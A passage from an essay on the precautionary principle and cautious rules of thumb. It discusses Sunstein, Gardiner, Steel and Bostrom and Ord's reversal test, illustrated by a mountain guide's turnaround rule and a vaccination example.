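The same problem affects precaution in law. In its strong form, the precautionary principle calls for regulation whenever an activity might threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. Sunstein's main objection is that this principle forbids every option, because every option carries risks.

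In the vaccination experiment, the strong principle forbids giving the vaccine, because the vaccine may kill the child, and also forbids withholding it, because the flu may then kill the child. On the ridge, the principle forbids going on because of the chance of an avalanche, and going down because a rock may hit someone on the way. It also forbids staying put if a storm may be coming.

Yet people who appeal to the principle usually think it tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and if a danger's worst outcome is frightening enough, they may disregard how unlikely it is. They also tend to mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit, and to think of nature as safe and human intervention as dangerous. For instance, a regulator who delays a new drug can imagine patients harmed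 by its side effects but may overlook those who die waiting for it.

If he is right, the principle gives guidance only when people overlook some of the dangers. A person who trains herself to "be careful" without deciding which dangers to guard against is likely to have the same trouble, because her habit will protect her only from the danger she happens to be thinking about.

Defenders of precaution reply that few of them hold the strong version. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development, covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. It says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, so people applying it still have to consider what a precaution costs.

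The philosopher Stephen Gardiner is more exact about when to take precautions. He restricts the principle to cases in which people lack reliable probabilities, some options could have unacceptable results, and people care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the safest option guarantees. They should then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. The guide's case doesn't meet these conditions, because she has an estimate of the risk and cares about reaching the summit, so her caution has to rest on expected value instead.

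Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein's objection more directly. He says a version of the principle can be used to recommend a precaution only if it doesn't also forbid that precaution. In the vaccination case, a version that applies to any risk of death fails this test. A version that applies only to risks above 8 in 10,000 passes, because it recommends preventing the flu, which kills 10 in 10,000, and doesn't forbid a vaccine that kills 5. But anyone who picked 8 to get this answer had already compared 10 with 5, so they didn't need the principle.

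Rechnitzer, in *Applying Reflective Equilibrium*, treats redundancy as one of three main objections to precautionary principles, along with the charges that they can't guide decisions and that they are irrational. Her case study tries to justify such a principle by reflective equilibrium. It starts with two well-known general statements, including the Rio Declaration's, then compares more specific candidates, such as versions of maximin. One example is solar radiation management, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to limit global warming. It is a hard case for a vague principle because both doing it and not doing it could be disastrous.

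These narrower principles avoid paralysis, but each applies to fewer cases. That tradeoff seems fair, since a principle that forbids everything gives no protection, and people can at least use a narrow one to decide what to do where it applies.

### Moving the rule both ways

Someone may also defend a cautious rule just because it is the existing one. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for this kind of attachment to the status quo. Under the test, people who think it would be bad either to increase or to decrease something should explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour it merely because they are used to it.

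Bostrom and Ord discussed proposals to raise human intelligence. Many people who think raising it would have bad results also think lowering it would be bad. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were the best one.

The guide can apply the test to her 14:00 turnaround rule. Suppose moving the time to 14:30 would let her parties reach summits worth 4 more units a season but add 9 units of expected loss from accidents. Moving it to 13:30 would lose summits worth 5 units and avoid only 2 units of expected loss. Her rule passes because both changes make things worse and she can explain that the slope becomes much more dangerous soon after 14:00. It would fail if her only reason for rejecting the changes were that guides have always turned back at 14:00.

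Failing the test doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. Bostrom and Ord allowed that there can be several good reasons to keep things as they are. The change itself can be disruptive or risky, and the present amount may be the result of a long process of adaptation. The valley's custom might have such a history, even if nobody there can describe it.

They added a double reversal test to deal with the costs of change. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe, permanent treatment would raise it by just enough to compensate. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless someone prevents it. If preventing it seems absurd, the higher level can't be so bad, and the original objection to raising intelligence looks like status quo bias.

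When the clocks go forward in spring, a guide's rule to turn back at 14:00 sends parties home an hour earlier by the sun, which provides a rough natural experiment. A guide who accepts this change without complaint, but would have rejected it as a proposal, may be attached to the number on her watch.

### Conditions for a useful rule

Nobody in these studies tested a complete set of conditions for a good cautious rule, but their results suggest what one needs.

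The rule should apply to a defined class of cases. An if-then plan already requires a cue for when to act, but the guide also needs to specify where the rule holds, for instance on sunny slopes without a fixed rope. Otherwise she may apply it on the shaded route, as Baron's participants applied "do no harm" in cases where it did more harm than good.

She also needs evidence about which way people usually err in those cases. Before the checklist, only about a third of patients in the pilot hospitals received all six basic safety measures. Leaving out precautions was the common mistake there, so a rule that prompted staff to take them was likely to help. The reluctant participants in the vaccination experiment were already too inclined to do nothing, so a habit of holding back when in doubt would have made their choices worse. They would have done better with a habit of vaccinating unless a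 doctor gave a specific reason not to.

The guide should also write down what she gives up by turning back, next to the danger. A note with only "late descents are dangerous" will still seem correct after a safer path cuts the added risk from 3% to 0.8%. With both written down, she can see that the risk has fallen below her 1% threshold. For the vaccine, the corresponding figure is the 10 in 10,000 children who would die of the flu without it.

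Finally, the guide should set a date to review the rule. She will need reports from parties that went on, since she can't supply these herself if she always turns back. She should also check what her company's guides did, because the Ontario figures show that a record of perfect compliance may reveal little. If several parties logged a 14:00 turn but reached the hut an hour later than they should have, she has to correct the log before she can judge the rule.
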